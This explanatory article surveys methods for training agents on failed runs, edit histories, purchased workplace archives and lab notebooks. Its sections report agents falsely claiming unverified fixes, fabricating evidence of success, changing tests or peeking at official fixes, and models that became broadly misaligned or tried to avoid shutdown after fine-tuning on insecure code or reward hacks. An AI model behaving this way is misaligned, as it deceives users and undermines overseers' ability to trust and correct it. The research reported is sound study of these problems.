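Some failures take too much compute for an agent to repeat. The SmolLM3 engineers noticed the effects of the shared random seed only after about a trillion tokens of training. To learn about that bug through GRPO, an agent would need a group of eight training runs of that size, and at least one would have to avoid the bug. The agent could get the same information from a written record of a few thousand tokens.

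## Keeping, dropping or marking failed agent runs

A developer who wants to train an agent may have thousands of earlier runs, many of them failures. For example, coding agents failed to fix the bug in 61% of the about 25,000 runs in SWE-smith, a public collection. The standard method, as Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, is to discard the failures. The developer could instead train on everything, mask the bad steps, label the failures, or pair each failure with a success and train the model to prefer the success.

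### Five treatments of one run

Suppose a calendar program rejects 29 February, and an agent works on the bug in six steps:

1. It runs the test that shows the bug.
2. It opens the file that handles dates.
3. It edits the function that prints dates, which is the wrong one.
4. It runs the test again, and the test still fails.
5. It undoes the edit and corrects the leap-year rule in the function that reads dates.
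6. It runs all the tests, which pass, and submits the change.

This run contains an error, but the agent repairs it. A second run is identical up to step 4 but fails. At step 5 the agent edits the printing function again, and at step 6, without running the tests, it reports that the bug is fixed.

Let ℓᵢₜ be the loss on step t of run i, the sum of −log p over the tokens the agent wrote at that step. The loss excludes the terminal's output under every treatment. Verma warns that a model trained to predict this output learns to make up results instead of running the command and reading the real output.

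Keeping only successes, which researchers call rejection sampling fine-tuning, gives

L = Σᵢ rᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ,

where rᵢ is 1 if run i passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The second run disappears. The first stays whole, so the model trains on the wrong edit at step 3 as well as on the repair. Keeping everything means setting every rᵢ to 1, and the model then also learns to claim success without testing.

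Loss masking sets the multiplier m to 0 for the whole of a bad step:

L = Σᵢ Σₜ mᵢₜ ℓᵢₜ.

A perfect mask would remove step 3 from the first run and steps 3, 5 and 6 from the second. The model would still read the wrong edit and learn to run the test afterwards.

Labelling keeps every step but adds a phrase cᵢ to the task, which tells the model whether the run succeeds:

L = −Σᵢ Σₜ log p(aᵢₜ | cᵢ, hᵢₜ).

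Here aᵢₜ is what the agent wrote at step t, and hᵢₜ is everything before it. When using the trained agent, the developer always gives it the phrase that marks success.

Pairing needs a success s and a failure f on the same task. A common loss for such pairs, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is

L = −log σ(β[log(p(s)/p₀(s)) − log(p(f)/p₀(f))]),

summed over the pairs. In this formula p₀ is the probability under the model before this stage of training, β is a positive constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the success and halves that of the failure, the loss falls to about 0.63 when β is 0.1.

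The two example runs share their first four steps, so the terms for those steps cancel, and the model learns only which continuation to prefer from step 5. It doesn't learn to avoid the wrong edit at step 3. To teach that, the developer would have to pair the failed run with one that made the right edit at that step. Training would then reduce the probability of everything the failed agent did from step 3 onward, including its sensible decision to run the test again.

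### Errors that agents repair and errors they don't

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs by seven models on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted notes on the runs, and people checked and finalised every label. Among the 610 successful runs, 71% contained at least one error that the agent repaired, and a repair typically took 5 steps. A developer who keeps only successful runs therefore still has plenty of examples of recovery.

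In each of the 1,184 failed runs, the team marked three steps: the decisive error, the point of no return, and the first visible sign of trouble. Half the runs had reached the decisive error by step 7, the point of no return by about step 12, and a visible sign by about step 16. Within a single run, the agent usually had less time to recover than the difference between these figures, as the median gap between the error and the point of no return was one step. "Point of no return" means only that the agent never got back on track after that step, since the researchers could not show that recovery was impossible.

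In one run, a command to enter a project's folder failed without printing anything. The agent continued as if the command had worked and built a whole website in the wrong place. The first error message appeared 17 steps after the run had become unrecoverable.

Visible errors were about equally common in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but the agent responded to at least one error signal before it was too late to recover in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. After that point, repeatedly repairing the wrong cause wasted the most steps, accounting for 39% of all wasted steps. In 26% of failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success.

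The agents used models from 2025, and newer models may fail later or recover more often. The difference between the two kinds of run still matters, because a developer who wants to teach recovery needs runs that include a recovery.

### Early results with labels and pairs

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Failure*, had GPT-3.5 solve school maths problems with a calculator. They then fine-tuned two Llama 2 models on its successful runs, with or without 10,000 failed ones. The label was a sentence in the prompt that asked for a correct or an incorrect solution. Average accuracy on four maths tests was:

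| Model and number of successes | Successes only | Plus unlabelled failures | Plus labelled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 2,000 | 55.9% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| 7B, 5,000 | 64.2% | 65.0% | 67.4% |
| 13B, 2,000 | 65.2% | 66.5% | 67.7% |
| 13B, 5,000 | 70.8% | 69.1% | 71.3% |

When the small model had few successes to learn from, most of the gain came from adding failed runs, and labelling them added little. When the larger model had more successes, unlabelled failures made performance worse and labelled ones barely helped.

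Adding failures also meant more training, but that can't explain the whole gain. When the failures came from a fine-tuned Llama 2 model instead of GPT-3.5, accuracy in the first row fell from 55.9% to 52.7%, even with labels. GPT-3.5's failures probably helped because they contained a lot of competent reasoning before reaching a wrong answer.

The wording of the labels hardly mattered, because the model only needed a way to tell the two groups apart. Accuracy in this test was 63.6% with the normal labels, 63.3% with "correct" and "incorrect" swapped, and 64.0% with two random strings.

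Song and colleagues (2024) proposed exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), in which an agent first imitates successful runs and then tries the tasks itself. ETO pairs each failure with a success, trains the model on the pairs with DPO, and repeats the cycle. They reported large gains over plain imitation on three kinds of agent task.

In *NAT* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the labelling work, training on pairs scored 49.6% on the maths tests, compared with 51.0% for successes alone and 55.9% for labelled failures. Wang's team ran the pair method itself and had limited resources for exploration, so the result doesn't settle which method is better. Pairing also has a practical problem, because GPT-3.5 failed all three of its attempts at about 2,000 of the 7,000 training questions, which left no success to pair with those failures.

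### Failed runs by coding agents

Slinko and colleagues compared three of the five treatments on real software bugs. They took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs from SWE-smith and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model that solved 7.0% of SWE-bench Verified before training. Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a critic and marked harmful steps for masking. After training, the model solved:

| Training runs | Solved |
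|---|---|
| Successes | 30.9% |
| Failures | 28.5% |
| Failures, masked | 29.7% |
| Successes and failures | 28.5% |
| Successes and masked failures | 32.2% |
| Masked successes and masked failures | 29.4% |

Surprisingly, training on failed runs alone raised the score by more than 20 points, only slightly less than training on successful runs did. The team read 20 runs by hand and classed at most 24% of the steps in failed runs as mistakes, so a model that imitates a failed run mostly imitates competent work.

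Adding masked failures beat training on successes alone by only 1.3 points. The team's 95% confidence interval is 0.4 to 2.3, but two models trained the same way with different random seeds could differ by 1.1 points. Adding the failures also doubled the number of runs. Another 5,000 successes might have helped more, if the developer could get them.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-World*, did compare sets of the same size. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,700 runs by a stronger model, about 2,300 of which had succeeded, and it then solved 15.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.0. It solved 10.1% when trained on only the successes and 12.4% when trained on a reduced set of 2,300 runs. The order was the same for a 14-billion-parameter model, which solved 21.3% with all the runs, 15.7% with only the successes and 18.0% with the reduced set.

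That is weak evidence that failures are worth more than successes, because the test has only 89 tasks and each student's scores with the two smaller sets differ by just two tasks. Failures also tend to come from harder tasks, so a developer who keeps only successes throws away the hardest part of the training set. The student may then do worse because it trained on fewer hard tasks, not because it saw fewer errors and recoveries. Running the teacher again on the hard tasks until it succeeded would separate the two explanations.

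Cheng and colleagues also tried subtracting the loss on failed runs instead of adding it, which trains the model away from everything in them. The smaller student's score fell to 9.0%, lower than when failed runs were left out. They attribute this to penalising the many correct steps in those runs. GRPO's negative weights do less harm, because useful steps can also appear in the group's successful runs.

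*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) found that filtering out failures hurt performance even more. Qwen3-8B scored 12.4% after training on all runs on a set of artificial tasks and 5.1% after training on only the successful ones. However, the filter discarded more than half the data, and the paper did not compare training sets of equal size.

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports the opposite result. Fine-tuning GLM-4.6, a much stronger model, on unfiltered runs cut its average score on five tests from 0.405 to 0.205, while using filtered runs instead raised it to 0.421. The results probably conflict because the models started at different skill levels. An 8-billion-parameter model that can hardly use a terminal can learn from almost any run by a better agent, but GLM-4.6 already had good habits that training on unfiltered runs could undo.

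The stronger the student model, the more selective a developer probably has to be, and passing the tests is a crude way to select runs. *Meta-Task* (2026) started with 5,004 runs that had passed and used a language model to remove the poor ones. Training on the remaining 3,221 raised the average score by 3.3 points. But *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 16 ways of filtering runs and found that the number of runs mattered more than their quality.

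Some developers now select runs by the agent's behaviour. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) keeps runs in which the agent works out the cause of an error and changes its approach, and drops those in which it ignores errors or assumes success without checking. The filter in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) can keep a run in which the agent stops honestly at an obstacle. *SWE-Lego* added about 4,000 failed runs in which the agent had found the right file but written a bad fix, and its 8-billion-parameter model improved from 41.0% to 42.2%. For research agents, *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) selects runs by score instead.

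### Finding the step to mask

How well a mask works depends on the method used to find the bad steps. Slinko and colleagues checked their critic against 444 human-labelled steps. It found 28% of the harmful steps, and 60% of the steps it flagged were harmful. Most of the harmful steps therefore stayed in the loss, but the model still improved.

Such a critic costs $660 for 5,000 runs, or about 13 cents per run. Human annotators cost far more. For *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), annotators spent 62.5 hours marking the first unrecoverable error in 170 failed runs, or 22 minutes per run. At that speed, marking the failures in SWE-smith would take about 5,600 hours.

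*SWE-Lego*'s method of searching for error messages takes almost no compute. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 40.2% to 42.2% and a 32-billion-parameter model's from 50.4% to 52.6%. But it misses errors that print no message, such as the failed command that sent an agent to the wrong folder. By design, it also leaves steps unmasked when the message comes from running a test or reproducing the bug, since an agent has to do both. It would mask nothing in the calendar example, because editing the wrong function is a valid command.

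*SWE-Lego*'s gains from masking come mostly from successful runs, whereas masking steps in successful runs lowered Slinko and colleagues' score from 32.2% to 29.4%. *SWE-Lego* masks invalid commands, which are nearly always worth removing. Slinko and colleagues instructed their critic to compare each step with the shortest correct path, so it may have removed useful exploration. An and colleagues saw a similar loss in theorem proving.

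In long software tasks, it may be unclear which step caused the failure. *FailForge* (2026) points out that a test result arrives only at the end and can depend on a decision made much earlier. *Motif 3* (2026), which describes a language model, goes beyond masking. It uses a preliminary model to find decisions in failed runs that were likely to go wrong, creates related examples, and obtains corrected actions for them. Like DAgger, this supplies the recovery that a failed run lacks, but it needs a source of correct answers.

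### Do models copy the failures?

The main objection to training on failed runs is that models copy what developers show them, and Wang and colleagues' maths agents did so. On one test, the agent trained only on successes made invalid calls to its tools 3.6% of the time. Adding unlabelled failures raised this to 10.5%, and adding labelled ones raised it to 7.9%, so the label reduced the copying but didn't prevent it. Accuracy still rose in both cases because the agents reasoned better.

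A masked step stays in the context, where models can still copy it. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested how six small models, of up to 1.7 billion parameters, behaved after a tool call failed. Seeing the failure raised the probability of repeating the same call from 0.06 to 0.54, measured over a fixed set of options. Replacing the exact text of the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

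The problem also occurs beyond tiny models repeating text, though larger agents may be less affected. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied labels) inserted failed turns into agents' histories while keeping the state of the task the same. Success fell by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than when they inserted neutral text of equal length.

Training can teach a model to use a failure in its context. In *FC-SWE* (2026), an agent that failed to fix a bug during RL got a second attempt, with its failed patch and the test results in its context. The trained agent recovered from 19.0% of its failures, compared with 12.6% when the second attempts in training began without a record of the first. This supports showing failures to a model more than it supports training the model to imitate them, because RL rewarded the agent for what it did after the failure.

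### From bad code to bad behaviour

Some training data teaches a model much broader bad behavior than copying an invalid command. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code and didn't tell the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none.

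In a control experiment, users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but the broad misalignment did not appear. The model seems to have learned from what the code implied about the assistant, which looks malicious when it hides a security hole but not when it helps a teacher.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with examples of gaming a test. Their dataset has more than 1,000 harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, in which the assistant exploits the grading method instead of doing the job well. GPT-4.1 gamed new tests after training on these examples. It also sometimes expressed a wish to rule over people or tried to avoid being shut down, neither of which was in the data.

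An honest mistake probably carries less of this risk. A model that learned from the SmolLM3 record to blame storage too readily would not have learned to deceive anyone. The final step of the failed calendar run is more worrying, because the agent tells the user it has fixed the bug without having checked.

### Stating the fault in the prompt

Inoculation prompting is a way to train on such examples with less harm. The developer writes training prompts that ask for the bad behaviour, then leaves the request out when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on programs that cheated to pass the given tests. The training prompts asked for code that would work only on those tests. The models learned less cheating than models trained with ordinary prompts, and still picked up most of the useful skills in the data. Tan, Woodruff and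 colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, used the method to reduce the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

Their explanation is that the prompt makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The loss −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the chosen option, shows how this could work. For a single choice, training pushes up the chosen option's score in proportion to 1 − p. The push is 0.9 if the model would cheat with probability 0.1, but only 0.1 if the prompt has already raised that probability to 0.9.

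Inoculation resembles labelling, since both put a phrase about the fault into the prompt. Random strings were good enough as labels in the maths experiments, but Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation worked better with prompts that made an untrained model more likely to misbehave. This fits how developers use the two kinds of model. In use, a labelled model always gets the phrase for success, so any pair of phrases that separates successful runs from failed ones will do. An inoculated model gets no phrase in use, so the request for misbehaviour in the training prompt has to account for the behaviour during training. The model may still misbehave if a later prompt asks it to.

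Both methods work only if somebody has found the fault. A filter that keeps only successful runs may miss it, because an agent can pass by cheating. *SWE-Lego* found its teacher model looking up the official fix in the project's version history, and so hid the later history from it. It also removed about 500 low-quality successful runs, including some in which the agent had changed the tests, and the score rose from 40.4% to 41.0%.

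A raw record of human or AI work will contain shortcuts like these, and if there is no separate test, fabricated results in a failed run may look like success. Before training on such a record, a developer should compare what the agent reported with what it ran. This takes a few seconds for the calendar run, because no test follows the last edit. The developer can then mask the false report, drop the run, or add a prompt that asks the agent to claim success without testing.

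## Edit histories and workplace records as training data

Agents leave complete records because the software that runs them saves every step, but people's records are patchier. A website may keep old versions of a program, a shared document may keep its edits, and a company may keep years of messages. Few researchers have trained models directly on such records. Most have used a program or a language model to reconstruct the steps from the finished product.

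### Real edits by students

Pencil Code is a free website where beginners write small programs, such as one that draws a snowman. It saves a copy each time a student runs a program. Alexis Ross, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces*, used nine years of these copies to compare real edits with finished programs. A trace is the sequence of versions one student ran for one project. It includes versions that crashed, but not the typing between runs.

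The researchers continued pretraining GPT-2 on three kinds of data. One model trained on the real traces, another on only the last program in each trace, and a third on synthetic traces, in which a computer program had built up each final version through small additions.

Traces repeat much of the same code from one version to the next, so they are far longer than final programs. The team therefore trained two more models on reduced sets of real and synthetic traces, each with as many unique tokens as the set of final programs. This is a fairly strict test of real traces, because the reduced set covers fewer projects.

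Each model then wrote programs for a given student and project title, and the researchers compared them with the student's real final program. Their measure, BLEU, counts matching runs of one to four tokens and gives an exact copy a score of 1. When both the student and the title had appeared in training, the GPT-2 model trained on real traces scored about as well as the one trained on final programs, and its programs were more varied. This was also true with equal tokens. The team repeated the equal-token comparison with OLMo-2, a newer model with 1 billion parameters:

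| Test programs | Trained on final programs | Trained on real traces |
|---|---|---|
| Known student, known title | 0.262 | 0.284 |
| New student, known title | 0.246 | 0.276 |
| Known student, new title | 0.042 | 0.059 |

Real traces did better on all three, though the first two gaps are only about twice the standard error of each score. BLEU measures resemblance to a beginner's program, including its faults, so a model could score well on it without being any better at programming.

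The evidence is stronger for predicting how students behave. Each model had learned a list of numbers to represent each student, and the researchers trained small classifiers to predict the student's habits from these numbers. The numbers from the real-trace model gave better predictions than those from the final-program model on every measure except the year the student was working. They were better even for habits visible in final programs, such as how often a student used a particular command.

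Training on real traces also helped models recover from errors. The researchers took programs by new students that had failed to run, along with the versions before them, and let the models continue. The model trained on real traces reached a program that ran in 60–64% of cases, compared with 39–45% for the model trained on synthetic traces. A second synthetic set, with edits that could add or remove lines anywhere, gave only 40–41%, so the lack of deleted faulty lines in the first set doesn't explain the gap. Ross and colleagues think the random edits failed because they treated every line alike, whereas people make more mistakes in some parts of a program than in others.

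The recovery test result fits the idea that process records help most after something has gone wrong. But a program that runs may not do what the student wanted, and a model can sometimes make a program run by deleting the line that crashed. The test also left out the model trained on final programs, so it compares training on real edits with training on artificial ones, not with training on finished work.

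When a strong student's ID replaced the original student's, more of the repaired programs ran, though they looked less like what the original student went on to write. The ID works a little like the labels on failed agent runs, because it lets a model learn from many weak programmers and then imitate a strong one.

### Finished programs cut into edits

The synthetic traces resemble those of LintSeq, a method from Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024), in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis*. LintSeq works backwards from a finished program. It deletes a random line and then runs a linter, a tool that checks code for errors without running it. It removes any other lines that the deletion has broken, repeats the process until nothing is left, and reverses the sequence. Suppose it starts with this program:

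```
r = 3
area = 3.14 * r * r
print("done")
```

If LintSeq deletes the first line, it also deletes the second, which refers to a variable that no longer exists. It deletes the third line in the next round. The training example reverses the deletions, so the model writes the third line first and then inserts the other two above it.

LintSeq builds such a sequence using only lines from the final program, so the sequence contains no abandoned code. LintSeq also invents the order in which the lines are added.

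Piterbarg and colleagues compared training on these edit sequences with training on finished code. They took about 88,900 programs with matching instructions, made five edit sequences from each, and fine-tuned models on either the edits or the whole programs for the same number of steps. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, a model with 150 million parameters solved 12.8% after training on edits and 9.1% after training on whole programs. For a model with 400 million parameters, the scores were 13.4% and 11.3%. The standard errors for most of these scores were around 2 points, so neither gap is strong evidence alone. But the comparison also included four larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters, and across the models the average gains on four tests ranged from 1.1 to 4.3 points. Training on edits also made the models' answers more varied, so taking many samples helped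 more.

The two small models scored 24–30% lower when the team divided the programs by deleting random lines without the linter than when it used LintSeq.

These gains can't have come from examples of failure, because the training data contained none. Training on five versions of each program may have helped, and code may be easier to learn in pieces that belong together. A model that improves after training on real edit histories could be improving for the same reasons. To find out what the errors and reversals contribute, a researcher would have to compare training on real histories with training on artificial ones that end in the same programs.

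### Pull requests

Professional programmers leave richer records on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared project. It usually comes with a description, comments from other developers, and a series of commits, the successive changes the programmer chose to save. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) collected 24 million pull requests for *SWE-RL* and filtered them to about 11 million.

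Although the team gathered the comments and intermediate commits, its RL method used a much simpler version of the data. The model received a bug report and some of the project's files, reasoned about the problem, and wrote a fix, or patch. The reward was −1 if the format was wrong. Otherwise it was the similarity between the model's patch and the one that the developers had accepted. The comparison tool, which is part of the Python language, computes

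similarity = 2M / (a + b),

where a and b are the lengths of the two patches and M is the number of characters that match. Patches of 100 and 120 characters with 88 matching characters would score 176 / 220 = 0.8.

The model therefore learned from the finished change and worked out the process on its own. A correct fix that looked different from the developers' fix would get a low reward. Rewarding only exact copies of the developers' fix worked less well, though, because the model almost never produced one.

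Wei and colleagues compared RL with SFT on the same selection of pull requests, for which Llama 3.3 had written the reasoning and edits. Given the right files, the RL model fixed 34.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified and the SFT model 29.6%. The accepted patches guided both kinds of training, so we can't tell from this result whether the comments and earlier commits would have helped.

The team also trained an 8-billion-parameter model extensively on raw pull-request data, and it solved 31.0% of the bugs when used in a system that also located the files. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) took a similar approach on a larger scale during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses large amounts of specialised text. It turned about 10 million pull requests into 68.6 billion tokens of reconstructed workflows, each of which presents the problem, the relevant files, and then the edits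 in order.

The files, code changes and order of the commits are real. A language model wrote a summary of each pull request and replaced vague commit messages such as "fix" with fuller ones. The developers inferred which files the programmer had read from the ones the programmer changed, so the workflow goes straight to the right files. It leaves out any search through the wrong ones, the test failures between commits, and the fixes that the programmer never saved. Both projects also kept only accepted pull requests.

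In early experiments, Wei and colleagues gave their model only the files that needed changing, and it learned to edit every file it saw. They fixed this by also including some relevant files that didn't need editing, chosen by another model.

*daVinci-Dev* adds a second kind of record, from runs in which the model GLM-4.6 tried to solve tasks made from pull requests. The data includes about 18,500 runs that passed the tests and 55,500 that failed. These runs contain real error messages and test results, but they record the model's choices rather than the original programmer's.

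After mid-training, the developers fine-tuned each model on either the public SWE-smith runs or the successful GLM-4.6 runs. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were:

| Mid-training data | 32B, SWE-smith | 32B, GLM-4.6 | 72B, SWE-smith | 72B, GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 53.0% | 38.0% | 56.6% |
| Python workflows | – | 52.9% | – | 56.5% |
| Python workflows and agent runs | – | 53.6% | – | 57.8% |
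| All workflows | 39.5% | 54.1% | 46.4% | 58.2% |
| All workflows and agent runs | – | 56.1% | – | 58.5% |

The workflows helped much more when the fine-tuning data was weak. When the models were fine-tuned on the GLM-4.6 runs, the 41.9 billion tokens of Python workflows made no difference, and the full set added only 1.1 to 1.6 points. Good examples of agents at work seem to have taught the models most of what the programmers' histories could.

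Even the larger gains are hard to attribute to process, because the baseline had no mid-training. Mid-training on 68.6 billion tokens of finished code might have produced the same improvement. The developers also compared their 72-billion-parameter model with Kimi-Dev, which had trained on about 150 billion tokens. Kimi-Dev's data also came largely from pull requests, but it separated skills such as finding files and editing them. After fine-tuning on SWE-smith, the two models scored almost the same, at 46.4% and about 46.0%. Keeping the steps together may therefore use data more efficiently, but neither model is a control trained on finished code.

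### Real and reconstructed writing

*ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) records the process in much finer detail. Ten graduate students installed a browser extension that logged their edits while they wrote computer science papers over four months. The published set contains 61,504 edits from five papers, and each edit is labeled with what the writer was trying to do.

The edit logs for the five papers record about 119,000 added words and about 63,000 deleted words. The deleted text is missing from the finished papers, but little of it is likely to record failed research. Producing text accounted for 57.4% of the edits, improving clarity for 11.5%, and correcting scientific content for only 0.7%. When a writer corrects a number, the log records the change but not the analysis that revealed the mistake, which happened elsewhere.

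Models that Le and colleagues fine-tuned on these logs got better at predicting what a writer would do next. They also switched between planning, drafting and revising in a more humanlike way, but the quality of their text still lagged. Five papers are too few to test whether editing logs would make a better research agent, and the team didn't set out to test that.

Nobody has logs like these for millions of papers, so Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the writing process in *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*. For each of 1.8 million papers, a language model wrote an imaginary request for the paper, an overall plan, and some deliberation before each section. The sections themselves are copied word for word from the original paper. The added text nearly doubled the dataset, from 30 billion tokens to almost 60 billion.

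The model that wrote the deliberation was given the section that came next, so its plans always work. A real author might have planned to report an experiment and then dropped it when the result disappeared, but the abandoned plan can't appear in the reconstruction unless the paper mentions it. If Medawar was right that papers misrepresent the thinking behind the work, a plan inferred from a paper will often repeat the misrepresentation.

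Unlike the developers of *daVinci-Dev*, Xu and colleagues ran a finished-text control. They gave Qwen2.5-7B further pretraining on 50 billion tokens, of which 30 billion were either reconstructed trajectories or plain papers and the other 20 billion were educational web pages. All the models then had the same fine-tuning for writing. GPT-5.5 graded their work on four tests, and the average scores were:

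| Further pretraining | Writing score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.90 |
| Web pages only | 51.08 |
| Plain papers and web pages | 52.12 |
| Reconstructions by a 4B model and web pages | 54.34 |
| Reconstructions by a 9B model and web pages | 53.48 |
| Reconstructions by a 27B model and web pages | 53.59 |

Two other AI judges also preferred the writing of the models trained on reconstructions to that of the model trained on plain papers, even though the reconstruction models had seen only about half as much original paper text. About half the text in each reconstruction was synthetic.

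The later fine-tuning examples also contained reconstructed deliberation followed by a finished answer, so the new data may have helped partly by giving the models early practice in that format. Xu and colleagues trained each model only once and had no human readers check the judges. The judged tests measured writing. On mathematics, science and coding questions, the models did about as well as one without further pretraining, and the team didn't report a plain-paper control for those questions.

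### What a reconstruction can't recover

A reconstruction can help with training and still contain no new information about what really happened. Let F be the finished work, R the real record of how people produced it, and K what the reconstructing model knows from other sources. If the model writes a reconstruction S from F and K alone, then

I(R; S | F) ≤ I(R; K | F),

where I(R; S | F) is the amount that S tells us about R once we already have F. The reconstruction can add only what the model already knew.

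A language model can still infer quite a lot about the process from the finished result. Given the final SmolLM3 code, a model trained on many debugging stories might guess that the engineers first suspected the storage. It might even have learned from other sources that nanosets slows down in long runs. But it couldn't work out from the code that copying the data to a replacement machine had taken an hour and a half, or which test ruled out the hardware. It could invent such details, but a model trained on them couldn't tell them from real ones.

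In LintSeq, K is little more than the rules that the linter checks, yet training still improved. A finished program already determines which lines depend on which, but a small model may not learn this easily from the program alone. Writing the dependencies out as steps can help even though it adds no information about the programmer. Xu and colleagues' best writing score came from reconstructions by a 4-billion-parameter model, which was smaller than the model trained on them. That makes it less likely that the gain came only from a stronger teacher's knowledge, although the smaller model was newer and may have contained information that the larger one lacked.

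Running the finished work can provide information that isn't available from reading it. When GLM-4.6 edited a project and ran its tests, it got error messages that weren't in the pull request. These messages show how the software behaves, including what happens when a fix is wrong, but not which fixes the original programmer tried.

Reconstruction is therefore most promising for teaching a model to work in steps, and least promising for teaching it facts about particular failures. The student programs are the best evidence that reconstruction loses something about how to recover from mistakes, since real edits led to working programs about 20 percentage points more often than artificial ones. But a simple program made those artificial edits, and a language model that imitated typical student mistakes might have closed some of the gap, as GPT-4o's realistic errors helped in LEMMA.

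### The market for emails, chats and tickets

AI companies have started to pay for records that they can't reconstruct. The Chinese newspaper report *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (科创板日报, 2026) describes one example. An employee files a support ticket because they can't log in to a website. Engineers discuss the cause on Slack, a workplace chat service, someone emails the solution, and GitHub stores the change to the code. Together these would make a process record much like the SmolLM3 story, but without the tidying.

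Many of the sellers are failed startups. Heise's *Lucrative internal data*, an April 2026 article drawing on Forbes reporting, put the usual price of a company's archive at $10,000 to $100,000. Some sellers got more, including the captioning company cielo24, which received "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for 13 years of messages, emails and tickets, according to a Forbes extract in beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*.

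Data companies also make offers for the records of healthy businesses. 科创板日报 reported that Mercor, a data company, offered up to $300,000 for the internal records of the software company Warmly eight days after Warmly announced its sale to HubSpot. Warmly's founder refused. Protege, another data company, handled at least $100 million of data deals between January and August 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) describes pitches that offered companies between $350,000 and $1.8 million, with one email raising the possibility of $2 million. The figures in these pitches come from brokers trying to win business, so actual payments may be lower.

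The best-known sale followed the collapse of Spirit Airlines. In August 2026 Google outbid Mercor with an offer of $10 million, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). The data included 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, and 176,000 employee records. The offer works out to about 1.7 cents per email or message, ignoring the employee records.

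The flight attendants' union objected on privacy grounds. A federal judge approved the sale in November, after Google and the union agreed on terms meant to anonymize the workers' data, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*.

Anonymity is hard to guarantee in this kind of data. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, filed a brief supporting the flight attendants. Its general counsel, Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, told WIRED that "it's not clear that anonymizing can fully get rid of privacy issues", a remark EPIC reproduced in *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*. A message with the names removed can still describe somebody's illness or a mistake that only one person could have made. Removing those details too could take away the context that makes the record useful.

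Public records raise a milder form of the problem. *daVinci-Dev* didn't explicitly remove programmers' identities from its general set of pull requests, and warned that the model might memorise contributors' names. Those programmers had at least chosen to work in public, whereas Spirit's staff wrote to one another without expecting their messages to train an AI system. The proceeds of such sales usually go to creditors and investors.

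Law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa told MIT Technology Review that no US federal law bans these sales, though she thinks employers should first get workers' express consent. Lawmakers in Washington state have proposed a bill that would ban the sale of records even with identities removed. European companies may have less freedom to sell. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*, points out that a defunct company there can't sell data it never had a right to.

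It is unclear how much buyers of workplace data benefit from it. Newsroom America reported that MIT Technology Review noted in October 2026 that no company had released tests comparing training on real workplace data with the alternatives. The prices paid for archives are weak evidence that the data helps, because buyers may not yet know how useful it is, or may want to keep it from competitors.

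Buyers may use the records to build training environments instead of training models to imitate them. Surge AI, for example, uses such records to build simulated workplaces where agents practise tasks through RL. The login ticket could become an exercise there, and the agent would make its own wrong guesses about the cause. The engineers' discussion might then be used only to help set up the fault and check the answer.

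## Failed laboratory experiments as training data

A failure can be worth recording even if nobody notes what happened next, as with the slowdown of nanosets in long runs. Laboratory notebooks contain many such failures. For example, a chemist heats certain ingredients to a certain temperature and no crystals form. These entries help locate the boundary between conditions that work and those that don't.

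### Why successes can't locate the boundary

Suppose a chemist tries to grow a crystal at different temperatures and levels of acidity (a lower pH is more acidic). In this invented example, three attempts succeed and three fail:

| Temperature | pH | Crystals? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 °C | 3 | Yes |
| 110 °C | 2 | Yes |
| 110 °C | 3 | Yes |
| 110 °C | 5 | No |
| 130 °C | 3 | No |
| 170 °C | 3 | No |

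A paper would normally report only the successes, which are equally consistent with a reaction that stops working just above 110 °C and one that works at any temperature.

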